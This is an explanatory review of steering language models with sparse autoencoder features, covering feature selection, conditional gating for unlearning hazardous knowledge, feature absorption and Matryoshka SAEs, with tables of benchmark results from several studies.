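Choosing individual features for their interpretability didn't consistently improve steering. The 10% of features with the highest interpretability scores steered 35% worse than the average feature on Gemma-2-2B and 19% worse on Gemma-2-9B, but 10% better on Qwen-2.5-3B. One feature for the symbol π had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of 0.

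The researchers then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. With their preferred setting, they computed −log p for the most likely token with and without amplification and took the difference. If the top probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, the change is −1.39. Both large rises and large falls count, and the measure doesn't depend on the feature's label or on which token becomes more likely. The average steering scores were:

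| Features chosen by | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

In this larger test, selecting features by output score raises the average by 71% to 80%, so the benefit isn't limited to one set of SAEs. The paper reports that selecting them by confidence improves on this by a further 52.5%, but the averages in the table differ by only about 30%. Even 30% is probably too high. For each SAE, the researchers tested several sets of features, some with only a few members, and kept the set that steered best, which will have scored well partly by luck.

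Vague labels may also have raised some scores. The paper describes one feature as hard to interpret but very good for steering, with a score of 1.32. Its label is "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". Almost any text contains such words, so a judge could give a high concept rating even if the feature had very little effect.

Among the features selected by confidence, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it selected features by a coefficient that links them to the model's answers. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect of steering. Between 21% and 50% of them, depending on the task, also had the wrong sign, so amplifying the feature moved the answer in the opposite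 direction to the one predicted.

### Features chosen by AI agents

An AI agent that can test many candidates might choose better features than an automatic score does. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 tasks on Gemma-2-9B, such as finding the best of 131,072 features for Portuguese or for real estate listings. The agents could write test texts and see which features were active on them, but could not steer with a feature before submitting it.

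The agents became good at finding features that detect a concept. The best agent scored 92.91 on detection, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect separation of texts with and without the concept. Reference features that human experts had chosen scored 98.92. The steering score is the rise in the judged presence of the concept above a baseline, as a percentage of the largest possible rise. The baseline is either no steering or steering with a random direction, whichever showed more of the concept. On this measure, the best agent scored 31.47 and the reference features scored 57.75.

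The results for real estate listings show how little detection can reveal about steering:

| Feature | Separation of texts (1 is perfect) | Steering effect (0–1) | Instruction followed (0–4) | Broken outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference feature | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.5 | – |
| Chosen in 7 of 9 runs | 0.917 | 0.900 | 1.1 | 32.5% |
| Chosen in 1 of 9 runs | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.1 | 52.5% |

Neither how well a feature separates texts nor how strongly it activates reliably predicts how well it steers. Two features separated the texts perfectly, but one had more than twice the steering effect of the other. One agent's feature for Portuguese ranked about 640th in activation on Portuguese texts, while the reference feature ranked 13th, yet the agent's feature steered slightly better (88.75 to 85.00).

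The experts also relied mainly on activation tests, so the gap between them and the agents doesn't prove that activations are useless for choosing steering features. Some of the agents misread their results. One submitted a feature for Portuguese that had been more active on an English translation than on the Portuguese original, and the feature had no steering effect. The experts also had an advantage on the detection score because they had used the evaluation texts when choosing their features.

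### Stronger effects or fewer side effects?

The output score measures how strongly a feature can promote its tokens, with no penalty for damaging the text. A feature that makes the model repeat "hair" can therefore score very highly. Selecting for output score should remove features that do nothing, which were the main problem in AxBench, but it may not remove features that harm the text.

The study of 90 SAEs has the best evidence that selected features don't cause extra harm. Average instruction ratings stayed roughly between 1.5 and 2 out of 2, whether the researchers used all features, those with high output scores or those that changed the model's confidence. Selection raised the overall score without making responses much less relevant. Selected features therefore seem to produce more of the concept than unselected ones for a similar loss of relevance, which is the kind of better targeting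 that matters for the purity argument. But the instruction rating only measures whether a response is on topic, and none of these studies tested whether selected features preserve knowledge or mathematical ability.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that substantial damage remains. Their features came close to prompting on the concept rating but scored lower overall, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and instruction following. When they amplified a feature for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. A feature for alcohol did less harm. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then added a warning about drinking. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research than in production.

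The features that agents chose in Tan and colleagues' benchmark did worse. On 13 tasks, the agents' features that differed from the experts' choice had on average only 10% to 20% of the largest possible effect. Even so, 21% to 32% of the outputs were broken, and the average rating for following the instruction was about 1 out of 4. The evaluators had tried to prevent broken outputs by looking for a steering strength at which five trial outputs stayed intact. One feature for clinical symptoms made the model introduce itself as a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes.

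Researchers can also select features for low side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) predicts, before any steering, whether a feature's effect is consistent across contexts and how much it changes other features. The predictions use information such as the feature's decoder direction and which other features are active alongside it. Screening features this way made steering cleaner in new contexts, but which of the two properties improved depended on the model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses the decoder directions to predict how strongly a feature must be amplified. In its example, a feature with many close neighbours in the dictionary caused refusals at a much lower strength than an isolated one. A lower strength should reduce the damage caused by the size of the push alone, but steering along a direction with close neighbours also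 moves the activation along those neighbours. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) deliberately adds similar features and reports better steering than statistical selection alone.

### Is selection still unsupervised?

Arad and colleagues present filtered features as an unsupervised method that competes with supervised ones. The output score itself is unsupervised, because it needs only a neutral prompt and the feature's own tokens. But it doesn't identify which feature matches a given concept. Users need labels to find that feature, and automatic labels are often wrong.

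Jørgensen and Hansen's supervised pipeline requires at least 50 tagged posts for each concept, as well as many untagged posts. The confidence method ranks features without labelled texts, but its reported scores depend on a judge's ratings of the steered outputs of several candidate sets. Choosing a feature with labelled texts saves no data compared with building a dense vector from them. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only features and prompts, although they could have computed mean-difference vectors from the same tagged posts and compared the vectors' side effects with those of the selected features.

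## When does acting only where a feature fires reduce damage?

Even a well-chosen feature can do damage if the experimenter adds its decoder direction d to every token. But the SAE's encoder also gives the feature's activation z(h) on each token, and the experimenter can use it to limit where the edit applies. The simplest edit of this kind removes the feature wherever it is active:

h′ = h − z(h)d

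Clamping a feature to zero and restoring the reconstruction error leaves h unchanged at tokens where the feature's activation z(h) is 0. Adding a constant vector, h′ = h + αv, changes h at every token, whatever the text is about.

Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, with an average activation of 4. If the feature's direction d has length 1, removing the feature edits only those 10 tokens, and the edits have a combined length of 40. Subtracting 4d at every token makes 1,000 edits with a combined length of 4,000, and 990 of them are on tokens where the feature was inactive.

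The 990 unsteered tokens can still change indirectly, because later layers let each token draw on earlier ones. If the text consists of ten documents of 100 tokens and all the activations fall in one of them, the model processes the other nine exactly as it would without steering. If each document contains one activation, all ten can change. A constant vector, however pure, affects all ten documents in both cases. Steering only where the feature fires also can't cause the loss of ability that O'Brien and colleagues caused by holding a refusal feature constantly high, at least in documents where the feature never fires.

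### Keeping regular expressions out of code

Karvonen and colleagues (2024) tried conditional steering on a practical problem from Benchify, a company that used a language model to write fuzz tests. These tests check a program by running it on many generated inputs. Benchify wanted tests without regular expressions, a compact notation for matching patterns in text, but the model kept using them. As the model wrote, the researchers computed the activations of chosen SAE features and shifted the residual stream along each feature's decoder direction by an amount corresponding to its activation.

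*Sam Marks's Shortform* calls this the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice, provided the result holds up. Benchify had already tried and given up on better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. The researchers also compared features with directions from probes, which they trained on examples they had collected. Steering with features worked better than all of these. The probes seem to have suffered because it was hard to collect examples that isolated the use of regular expressions. Prompting apparently failed because the task instructions were so long that changing them to fix this one fault made the model break other instructions, whereas feature steering had fewer side effects.

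Marks gives no success rates or scores on other coding tasks, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Marks also thought there was about a 30% chance that the researchers had just been unlucky with their probe data. They hadn't tested an obvious alternative, detecting regular expressions in the finished code and generating that part again. Probes also steered badly in AxBench, so a mean-difference vector would have been a harder test.

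### Removing a topic's knowledge

More measurements come from studies of unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a model. Many use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A successful method reduces accuracy on one of these subjects to about 25%, the level of guessing, without reducing accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions. The usual baseline is RMU, which fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text.

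Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) ran the first test with SAE features in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. When they set a biology feature to zero, Gemma-2B still gave the right answer to a sample question with a probability above 0.99. Other features, or the part of the activation that the SAE didn't capture, presumably carried the same information. So the researchers clamped the feature to a negative value wherever it was active. At about −20, the model became just as confident in a wrong answer, and its accuracy on unrelated questions didn't fall until the clamp went beyond −30.

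Clamping a feature to −20 only where it fires is still a conditional edit, but it does more than remove the feature. On a token where the feature's activation is 4, the clamp moves the residual stream by 24 units, six times as far as removing the feature would.

Removing more knowledge took more features, and the side effects grew. On Gemma-2-2B, clamping 10 to 50 features could match RMU's effect on the hazardous questions. Compared with RMU, it harmed accuracy on unrelated questions more but raised the model's loss on ordinary web text less, as expected of features that seldom fire there.

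Two studies from 2025 made the condition for intervening stricter. One of them, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko et al., 2025), raised the activation a feature needs to trigger the clamp. In a second version, the same kind of trigger clamps a refusal feature instead of the biology features.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, made one decision for the whole input. They compute

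ρ(x) = (tokens in x on which any chosen feature is active) / (all tokens in x)

and steer only if ρ(x) exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of ρ on ordinary text, which means that 5% of that text would trigger steering. Both studies compared their methods with RMU on hazardous biology:

| Study and method | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues: unmodified | 58.60% | 57.10% |
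| RMU | 31.50% | 58.34% |
| Biology features clamped | 29.85% | 55.17% |
| Refusal feature clamped | 27.18% | 53.52% |
| Muhamed and colleagues: unmodified | 100% | 100% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% |
| Farrell and colleagues' method | 59.22% | 99.03% |
| Features clamped in flagged inputs | 29.64% | 99.34% |

The unmodified model scores 100% in the second study because Muhamed and colleagues kept only questions it answered correctly whatever the order of the options. They also chose each method's settings to minimise WMDP accuracy while keeping at least 99% of MMLU accuracy.

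Khoriaty and colleagues' approach had more side effects than RMU by their own figures, though they describe it as having fewer. Their two clamping methods lowered MMLU accuracy by about 2 and 4 points, while RMU left it slightly higher than before. The method from Muhamed and colleagues did much better, removing far more hazardous knowledge than RMU with nearly the same side effects.

However, the unrelated questions were an easy test. In the biology test, they covered history, geography, computer science and human aging. For the cybersecurity test, Muhamed and colleagues replaced computer science, the subject most likely to trigger steering by mistake, with biology. In the biology test, the model lost accuracy only on human aging, the subject closest to the target.

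Their other benchmark, MUSE, is harder because the text to forget overlaps with the text to keep. One task is to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep the contents of a fan wiki about them. The score for knowledge of the novels fell from 33.90 to 1.79, while the score for the wiki rose slightly, from 35.28 to 37.10. RMU barely changed either score. The researchers set the threshold using the text to be kept, so these results show how well a gate can work when the user has examples of the related material they want to protect.

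### Is the benefit in the condition or the direction?

These results don't show that decoder directions are cleaner than dense vectors, because a dense vector can be conditional too. The general form is

h′ = h + g(h)αv

where g(h), the gate, is between 0 and 1. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) uses a dense vector for each part. One vector detects a condition, such as adult content, and switches on another that produces refusal. *GAPS* (2026) describes this as a hard gate and contrasts it with a method in which a probe's output scales the steering continuously.

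The gate doesn't need an SAE either. Subhash and Josh report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that probes built on SAE features do not consistently beat ordinary ones, even under difficult conditions. In AxBench, mean-difference vectors detected concepts much better than features chosen by label. One practical advantage of features is that their labels can replace training examples. When Muhamed and colleagues chose 20 features by searching the labels for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity", their method still beat RMU, although they picked the best of several thresholds.

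Their method also relies less on the SAE than it might seem to. Once an input is flagged, it clamps all the chosen features to −c on every token, including tokens where they are silent. On those tokens the edit is always

−c(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k)

which is a constant vector. Within a flagged input, the method is therefore close to ordinary steering with the sum of several decoder directions, and its selectivity comes from the decision about which inputs to steer.

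Two experiments keep the direction fixed and change only the condition for applying it. Muhamed and colleagues applied the same clamps with and without the gate. Without the gate, clamps stronger than 100 removed the hazardous knowledge but also lowered MMLU accuracy. The gated clamps removed a similar or greater amount of hazardous knowledge while keeping MMLU accuracy above 99%.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, built one direction from SAE features for toxic language and subtracted it at the same strength on different tokens. Their simpler gate steers the tokens that are furthest from the wanted behaviour. Another gate also counts how far recent tokens have lagged. The control chooses tokens at random. These are the perplexities of Gemma 2 2B's answers to general instructions:

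| Share of tokens steered | Random gate | Current token only | With recent history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6 | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 27.8 | 26.5 |

Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered. The better gates also produced more varied text, so their lower perplexity doesn't come from repetition. When few tokens could be steered, the better gates changed the targeted behaviour two to three times as much as the random gate. So the choice of tokens alone can make the same direction more effective and less harmful. Both of the better gates use a dot product with the steering vector and don't run the SAE, so a gate could also be built from a mean-difference vector.

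Eshraghi and colleagues also tested a safety prompt. Judges preferred the prompted answers to the unprompted ones only 42% to 46% of the time, about the same as for steering every token. With half the tokens steered, judges preferred answers from the two better gates 56% to 57% of the time. But this comparison gives conditional steering an advantage unrelated to features, because the prompt was present on every input and prompts can be conditional too.

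Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tested gated dense vectors in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. A small separate text encoder compares each request with clusters of the material to be forgotten. If the request is similar enough to a cluster, the method subtracts a vector built from that cluster's average activation, then rescales the model's activation to its original length. This lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, and its MMLU accuracy from 58.90% to 58.05%. RMU did slightly worse on both, leaving accuracy at 28.20% on the hazardous questions and 57.50% on MMLU. Gated dense vectors can therefore also beat RMU, but this study used a different model and subject from the SAE studies, so we can't rank the two kinds of vector by comparing their results.

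The main tests used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget facts about fictional authors. Applying a single dense vector to every input reduced the smallest model's score to zero on the material it was meant to retain, while gated vectors left that score within 0.01 of its original value. Turani and colleagues then kept the gate and replaced the vector with an instruction to refuse. The retention score was the same, but the score for suppressing the target facts fell from 0.68 to 0.13 on one set and from 0.63 to 0.14 on another. The suppression score depends on the probability of the true answer, which a refusal instruction isn't designed to lower. Even so, changing the intervention while keeping the gate changed the effect on the target facts but not the damage elsewhere.

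### Experiments that change only the direction

Farrell and colleagues came closest to testing decoder directions under a fixed condition. When the biology features fired, they clamped randomly chosen features instead. On Gemma-2-2B, the model forgot much less than when the biology features themselves were clamped, and its loss on ordinary text rose more. On the older Gemma-2B, random directions worked as well as the real ones. The reason for the disagreement is unclear because the two tests used different SAEs, layers and ways of choosing features. The Gemma-2B result suggests that unlearning sometimes requires only a good detector and a large enough disruption.

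The refusal version of Khoriaty and colleagues' method also supports this. It clamped the refusal feature to −500, which should push the model away from refusing, but it removed more biology knowledge than clamping the biology features did. It also used more trigger features and a stronger clamp, so the direction wasn't the only difference. RMU may also work partly like a gate, since Farrell and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it teaches the model to detect harmful prompts and then add a large vector that overwrites the residual stream.

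I found no experiment that compares a feature's decoder direction with a mean-difference vector using the same gate for both. In 2024, Farrell and colleagues proposed comparing their features with dense steering vectors, and Muhamed and colleagues' gate would make this easy. An experimenter could keep the gate, replace the clamps with a mean-difference vector for hazardous biology, and adjust the vector's strength until WMDP accuracy matched the accuracy with clamping.

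Average MMLU accuracy would be a poor way to compare the results, though, because a good gate hides the difference between directions:

average damage = (share of harmless inputs steered) × (damage when steered)

Suppose a dense vector lowers accuracy by 20 points on the harmless inputs it steers, and a feature lowers it by 10. If the gate fires on 1% of harmless inputs, the average losses across all harmless inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 points, a difference too small to detect on most benchmarks. A comparison of the two directions should therefore use inputs on which the gate fires and a task that still requires useful output. In unlearning, nonsense may be an acceptable answer to a flagged question, and Khoriaty and colleagues' steered model did produce gibberish when they attacked it. Benchify's task would suit the comparison better, because a fuzz test still has to run after the regular expression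 is removed.

### Misses, false alarms and absent behaviour

A conditional method can't work on cases that its gate misses. In Muhamed and colleagues' test, the model's 29.64% accuracy on hazardous questions is what we would expect if the gate missed about 6% of them and the model guessed on the rest. Turani and colleagues' gate fired on 86% of the questions about authors the model was meant to forget, and on 74% when the researchers wrapped those questions in jailbreak prompts. An SAE feature can also miss clear cases of its concept because a more specific feature has absorbed them.

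Lowering the threshold catches more target inputs but also steers more harmless ones. Muhamed and colleagues found the best balance between the 90th and 95th percentiles. Below that range, general knowledge suffered more, and above it more hazardous questions got through. False alarms are most likely on harmless text about topics close to the target. For example, the biology feature that Farrell and colleagues studied was active on natural selection and adaptation in general. Clamping it probably harmed ordinary biology too, but they tested for side effects with questions on unrelated subjects, which didn't measure that.

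Conditional removal also cannot add a behaviour that is absent. If a politeness feature is inactive because the model is being rude, z(h) is 0 and there is nothing to remove or scale up. Steering then has to be triggered by something other than the feature, such as a harmful request when the goal is to add refusal. For a tone or format that the user wants throughout every answer, there may be no obvious condition.

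However, some added behaviours don't need an edit on every token. Eshraghi and colleagues also steered models towards fear and sadness, using the gate that accounts for recent history. This gate steered mainly where the text expressed too little of the emotion, which is the reverse of acting where a feature fires. It steered about half the tokens and achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering them all.

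## How do feature splitting, absorption and dictionary width limit precision?

SAE features miss some cases because of the way SAEs learn. The same process changes the decoder directions used for steering, so a specific feature can contain more than its label describes.

### A feature that misses "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the problem using the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. They had Gemma-2-2B name the first letter of single words, trained a linear probe for each letter, and looked for SAE features that tracked the same letters.

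One SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 features, had a feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S". It detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A different feature, active on variants of "short", fired instead.

The researchers then removed features from the activation on "short", one at a time, and measured how far the score for the letter S fell relative to the other letters. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect, but the effect was no longer significant when they first took the "starts with S" component out of that feature's decoder direction. On this word, therefore, the decoder direction of the "short" feature contained the first-letter information. Its cosine with the probe for S was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but the "short"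 feature fired about five times as strongly as the main feature, so the two supplied similar amounts of "starts with S".

This problem, called feature absorption, is worse than feature splitting, which divides a concept into pieces that are easy to recognise. In one case of splitting, at layer 0, one feature was active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". A user who finds both features still covers the whole concept. Absorption is harder to notice because the words a feature misses look arbitrary, and someone reading the passages that most activate the "starts with S" feature would see only words starting with S.

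Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes a case only if the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

### Why absorption lowers the training loss

SAE training penalises active features. Every "short" token starts with S, so representing "short" and "starts with S" separately takes two active features. One active feature is enough if the decoder direction for "short" includes the direction for "starts with S".

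Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the loss. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and give the two SAE features these encoder vectors e and decoder directions d:

e₁ = f₁ − δf₂, d₁ = f₁

e₂ = f₂, d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

On any other word starting with S, the activation is f₁, so the general feature fires at 1 and the specific one at 0. On "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂. The general feature then fires at 1 − δ and the specific one at 1, and the reconstruction is

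(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is exact for any δ. But the total feature activation on "short" is 2 − δ, so it falls from 2 to 1 as absorption becomes complete. If a share p of tokens are "short" and a share q are other words starting with S, the average penalty is proportional to

p(2 − δ) + q

and as long as p is above zero, more absorption means a lower loss.

In the proof, d₂ can grow to a length of √2. Many SAEs keep every decoder direction at length 1, so under complete absorption the "short" feature has to fire at 1.41, which is still less than 2. In SAEs that limit the number of active features, absorption frees a place for another feature, and the researchers found absorption in these SAEs too.

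Absorption can happen even when the specific concept sometimes appears without the general one. In one simulation, the specific concept appeared with the general one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were present, the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1, and the specific feature's decoder direction made up the difference.

### What absorption does to steering

In the proof, the general feature's decoder direction d₁ stays equal to f₁ regardless of how much absorption occurs, but its encoder misses some inputs where the concept is present. In this simple model, adding a constant multiple of d₁ should therefore be as precise as it was without absorption. Absorption causes problems for methods that use the feature's activation. For example, removing the feature wherever it is active does nothing on "short", where its activation is 0 but the concept is present, so this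 removes only part of the concept.

Clamping causes the opposite error. Suppose the experimenter clamps the "starts with S" feature to 3. On an ordinary S word, the feature's activation is 1, so the clamp adds 2 units and the concept ends up at 3. On "short", the feature's activation is 0, so the clamp adds 3 units. The "short" feature already supplies 1 unit of the concept, so the concept ends up at 4.

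After a feature splits completely, the dictionary may have no separate direction for the general concept. If "punctuation mark" has split into commas, periods and question marks, the general direction is present only as part of the three specific ones. Steering with any one of them gives part of the general concept, plus a preference for one mark that the user didn't ask for.

The specific feature has a different problem. With complete absorption and a length of 1, its decoder direction is

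d₂ = 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂

and pushing the activation 8 units along f₂ also pushes it 8 units along f₁. This is a worse mixture than the impure dense vector in the worked example, which added 6 unwanted units for 8 wanted ones. The real "short" feature was much purer. With a cosine of 0.12, a push of 8 units along its decoder direction adds about 1 unit along the probe direction for S. But experimenters often scale the strength to a feature's highest activation, and features that fire strongly then get a longer push.

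The extra content a feature absorbs isn't always a side effect. The word "short" starts with S, so any vector that makes a model write "short" also makes it write a word starting with S. Partial absorption is more of a concern, because the specific concept doesn't imply the general one. If a feature for nurses had absorbed part of the direction for women, steering towards nurses would also push the model towards women, even in sentences about male nurses. The feature's label probably wouldn't mention this, since the passages that activate it would be about nurses either way.

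### Why a wider dictionary doesn't settle the matter

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs, as they get wider, approach a single complete list of features that can't be divided further. They used eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two on Gemma-2-2B.

In one study, researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction captured something the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated something already represented. They found many of both kinds. When the dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the larger SAE's features were new, and the rest represented concepts the smaller SAE already covered, but more sparsely.

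Some of these were narrower versions of old features, as expected from splitting, and others were combinations of old features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active. The larger SAE has a lower sparsity penalty, but it has no feature for blue alone. Someone who steers with "blue square" to get more blue will get squares as well.

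Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real model by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows what the decoder direction contains, but not how much of that content would appear in steered text.

A wide dictionary therefore covers more concepts, but its features may be fragments or combinations of them. A narrow one has broader features and misses some concepts. Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths and choosing one to suit the task. Sparsity involves a similar tradeoff. In the first-letter tests, features in very sparse SAEs tended to have few false alarms and many misses, while those in less sparse SAEs tended to have the reverse.

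### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy changes the training loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. On Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, the main part of the loss is

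Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

summed over the five dictionary sizes.

The proof about "short" can be extended to show why this helps. Suppose the general feature is in a small dictionary and the specific one is only in a larger one. The small dictionary then reconstructs "short" as (1 − δ)f₁, with a squared error of 1 + δ². Absorption adds δ² to the error and reduces the penalty by λδ, where λ is the penalty's weight. Their total is lowest at δ = λ/2 instead of δ = 1, so there is almost no absorption when λ is small.

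The effect appears in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for the names too, but its general feature still activated on them.

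Bussmann and colleagues also compared a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B with a standard design called BatchTopK, both with about 40 features active per token:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka design had slightly worse reconstruction and took about 50% longer to train. But its features' decoder directions overlapped less with one another, and on most measures it improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse.

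*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the same useful features may not recur when someone retrains the SAE or changes its sparsity. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes another design for nested concepts, based on matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes a third design and still measures absorption with first letters. First letters are convenient because the answers are certain, but few people want to steer towards a letter, and a low absorption rate for letters may not carry over to honesty or refusal.

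A better absorption score doesn't guarantee better steering either. In their main experiments, Bussmann and colleagues removed features but didn't steer with them. In one test, they removed the features for one class of text and checked whether a classifier for that class became less accurate while classifiers for other classes did not. Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than the alternatives, so their features seem to be better isolated. But the classifiers used the model's activations, not text it wrote, and removing a feature doesn't involve the large changes to the activations that make steered text incoherent.

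*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* measured steering with 90 SAEs, but none of its five designs was Matryoshka and all the SAEs had about 16,000 features, so it can't show whether less absorption or a different width would help. If the simple proof is a good guide, Matryoshka training should help conditional methods most, because general features would miss fewer of the tokens they should fire on. It should also make specific features purer. It should make less difference to the simplest method, adding a general feature's decoder direction at every token, because absorption doesn't change that direction.

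### Putting split features back together

If a concept has split, an experimenter can steer with several of the pieces at once. Suppose that each piece has the decoder direction

dᵢ = 0.71t + 0.71uᵢ

where t is the shared concept and the uᵢ are unrelated details, all at right angles. Pushing 8 units along t with a single piece adds 8 units along its detail. Using four pieces equally adds 2 units along each of four details, which have a combined length of only 4. With n pieces, the unwanted part shrinks by a factor of √n.

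Liu, Wang and Zou tested a method of this kind in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026). The usual approach scores every feature by how differently it activates on texts with and without the target, then combines the top k, typically a hundred or more. They first kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of the 32 draws steered better than the top 100, which showed that the top k is not the best set.

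Their method goes through the high-scoring features in turn and, for each one, adds the features with the most similar decoder directions, as long as these also score fairly well. Less similar features get less weight. The researchers tested the method with four ways of scoring features on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The three tasks were favouring one source of knowledge over another, changing sentiment and reducing toxicity. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons. About half the gains were under 1.3 points, and the largest was 4.5. Fluency changed by no more than 0.04 on a scale where unsteered text scored about 4 to 4.7.

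The similarity of the added features seems to matter. On one toxicity test, steering with the top-scoring features had a success rate of 68.57%. Adding similar features to the core set gave 70.22%, while adding random ones from the same pool gave 66.97%. Using ten times as many features gave 66.21%.

The study also includes a mean-difference vector. These are the results for sentiment on Llama-2-7B:

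| Method | Success rate | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 38.16% | 4.43 |
| Mean-difference vector | 44.95% | 4.37 |
| Features scored by mean activation | 59.67% | 3.98 |
| The same, with similar features added | 62.69% | 3.95 |
| Features scored by mutual information | 65.63% | 4.26 |
| The same, with similar features added | 66.94% | 4.26 |

The last combination raises success by 29 points and lowers fluency by 0.17, while the mean-difference vector raises success by 7 points and lowers fluency by 0.06. The combination gains more success per unit of fluency lost, which favours the features. But the methods aren't matched on success rate, and the fluency score is based on short sequences of words, so it probably detects repetition better than other damage. The result also concerns a weighted sum of many features, which is very different from steering with one feature for one concept.

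Similarity between decoder directions is an imperfect sign that two features are parts of the same concept. One high-scoring feature, labelled as differing perspectives in relationships, had neighbours labelled as women's health issues at work (cosine 0.54) and coding errors (0.44). Either some of these labels are wrong or unrelated features can have quite similar directions. By contrast, a feature for strong frustration or anger had a cosine of only 0.20 with a feature for profanity.

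### Can a feature's side effects be predicted?

Decoder directions overlap, so steering with one feature also moves the activation along the directions of others. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026), Duan tested whether these overlaps and other facts available beforehand predict the effects of steering with a feature.

The study took 300 features from each of four combinations of model and SAE. For each feature, Duan added the decoder direction at a strength of 1 to the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly and others weakly or not at all. Let Δᵢ be the change in the model's scores for all possible next tokens in passage i, and Δ̄ the average change over all the passages. Then

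stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

which is 1 if steering always changes the output along the same line. A second measure uses an SAE at a later layer and counts how many of its common features change by more than 0.05:

collateral = (average number of later features that change) / (average length of Δᵢ)

Dividing by the length of Δᵢ allows for features that simply have a larger effect.

Decoder crowding is the average absolute cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 small, more crowded features changed more later features (a rank correlation of 0.466, before dividing by the size of the effect). In Pythia-70M, crowding correlated with lower stability (−0.360). In Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B, though, the best predictor of how many later features changed was how strongly the decoder direction acts directly on the output tokens (correlations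 of 0.391 and 0.464). In Gemma-2-2B, the best single predictor of stability was the length of the encoder vector.

Duan then combined the predictors, ranked features that the prediction model hadn't seen, and steered with the ones predicted to be cleanest and messiest on new passages:

| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
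| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 |
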